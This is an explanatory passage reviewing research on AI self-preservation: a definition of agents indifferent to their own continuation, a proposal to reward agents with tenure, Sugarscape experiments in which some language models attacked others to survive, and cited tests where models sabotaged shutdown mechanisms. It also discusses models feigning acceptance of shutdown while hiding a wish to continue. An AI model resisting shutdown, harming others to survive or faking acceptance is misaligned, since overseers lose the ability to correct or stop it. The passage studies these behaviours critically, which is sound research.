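Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes building systems that do not value their own continuation. This differs from making a system defer to people who want to shut it down, because the aim is to remove the competing interest altogether. In the formal definition, $s$ and $s'$ are two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is operating. The agent's utility $U$ and the achievement of its goal $G$ must satisfy

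$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s')$$

for every such pair. The agent may value its operation for what it contributes to the goal, but not for its own sake.

The fruit picker, however, already satisfies this definition if its goal is to collect fruit. It does not value its own operation as an end, but it would resist shutdown if nobody else would pick the fruit. The definition rules out valuing survival as an end, but not as a means to another goal. Mao allows for this, and expects an agent to be nearly indifferent to shutdown only when its future contribution is uncertain or somebody else could replace it. This agrees with the earlier result that an agent gives up nothing to save a tree that someone will replace at once.

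Another proposed rule would prevent the system from treating its own existence as a variable in its plans. This rule goes beyond the definition and would also remove the instrumental incentive, if a trained system could reliably follow it. Mao acknowledges that the definition cannot be applied directly to trained networks, because they have no explicit utility function, and that a system could still deceive people to achieve its goal.

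The evidence so far concerns how models write. Mao scored 600 texts from six models for features such as acceptance of an ending, and found that training one model on 500 synthetic examples shifted all five measures in the intended direction. Mao did not test whether the model would accept being shut down, and warns that a system might act calm and accepting while hiding a preference to continue.

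### Paying an agent with continued employment

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses continued operation as part of an agent's reward. It proposes personal assistants that keep the same identity and memory for months, earn bonuses for verified work, gain authority over time and receive some rewards only if they stay in service long enough.

Su calculates how much an agent must value the future before the threat of losing its bonuses makes it work hard. If hard work is worth $u_H$ per period to the agent and slacking is worth $u_L$, the discount factor must be at least

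$$\frac{u_L - u_H}{u_L}$$

when this is positive. With $u_H = 3$ and $u_L = 4$, for example, the threshold is 0.25.

The proof assumes that slacking always leads to the loss of all future bonuses and that hard work never does, although in the model either can succeed or fail. If slacking leads to a verified failure 30% of the time and hard work 10% of the time, the inequality for protecting a condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.67. An agent must value its future much more when effort only improves its chances of keeping its position than when effort guarantees it.

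That interest also gives it a reason to resist replacement. Su states that making continued operation valuable to an agent means it loses something if terminated, and that a capable agent could learn to protect itself. The suggested safeguards include limited authority at first, independent audits and an easy way to reset the agent. But a reset wipes out the agent's accumulated tenure, so a reset is what such an agent has most reason to prevent.

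In Su's simulation, removing tenure lowered the return on investment by only 0.1%. The other incentives already made effort worthwhile, so tenure might matter more in other settings. In the simulated setting, a designer who used tenure would risk resistance to shutdown for almost no benefit.

### Language models short of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

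In the harshest test, two copies of a model started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. All the rates are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance alone about 8% of the time.

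In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Turning back could reflect a preference for survival, but the task also gave the agents a reason to stop, since an agent that died on the way would not collect the treasure.

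Masumori and Ikegami call the behaviour evidence of survival instincts and attribute it to the models' training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Whether or not they are right, the behaviour is weak evidence about reward because, as in GovSim, the researchers prompted the models but did not train them on the outcomes. The extra sentence changed no rule or payoff, so any change in behaviour it caused came from the wording alone.

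Mentioning rewards in a prompt can also have no visible effect. In an experiment on 60 office tasks, Su told models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. With a fixed model and budget, the success rate was 86.7% with this message and 90.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the tasks were too easy to show an improvement, but the result is another reason not to treat a promise in a prompt as a reward.

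Prompted behaviour can still be dangerous, whatever its source. Mao cites tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of trials. Such tests measure what a deployed model may do, but they cannot separate the effects of past rewards, training text and the prompt. To isolate the effect of a gated reward, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without the gate and give them identical prompts.
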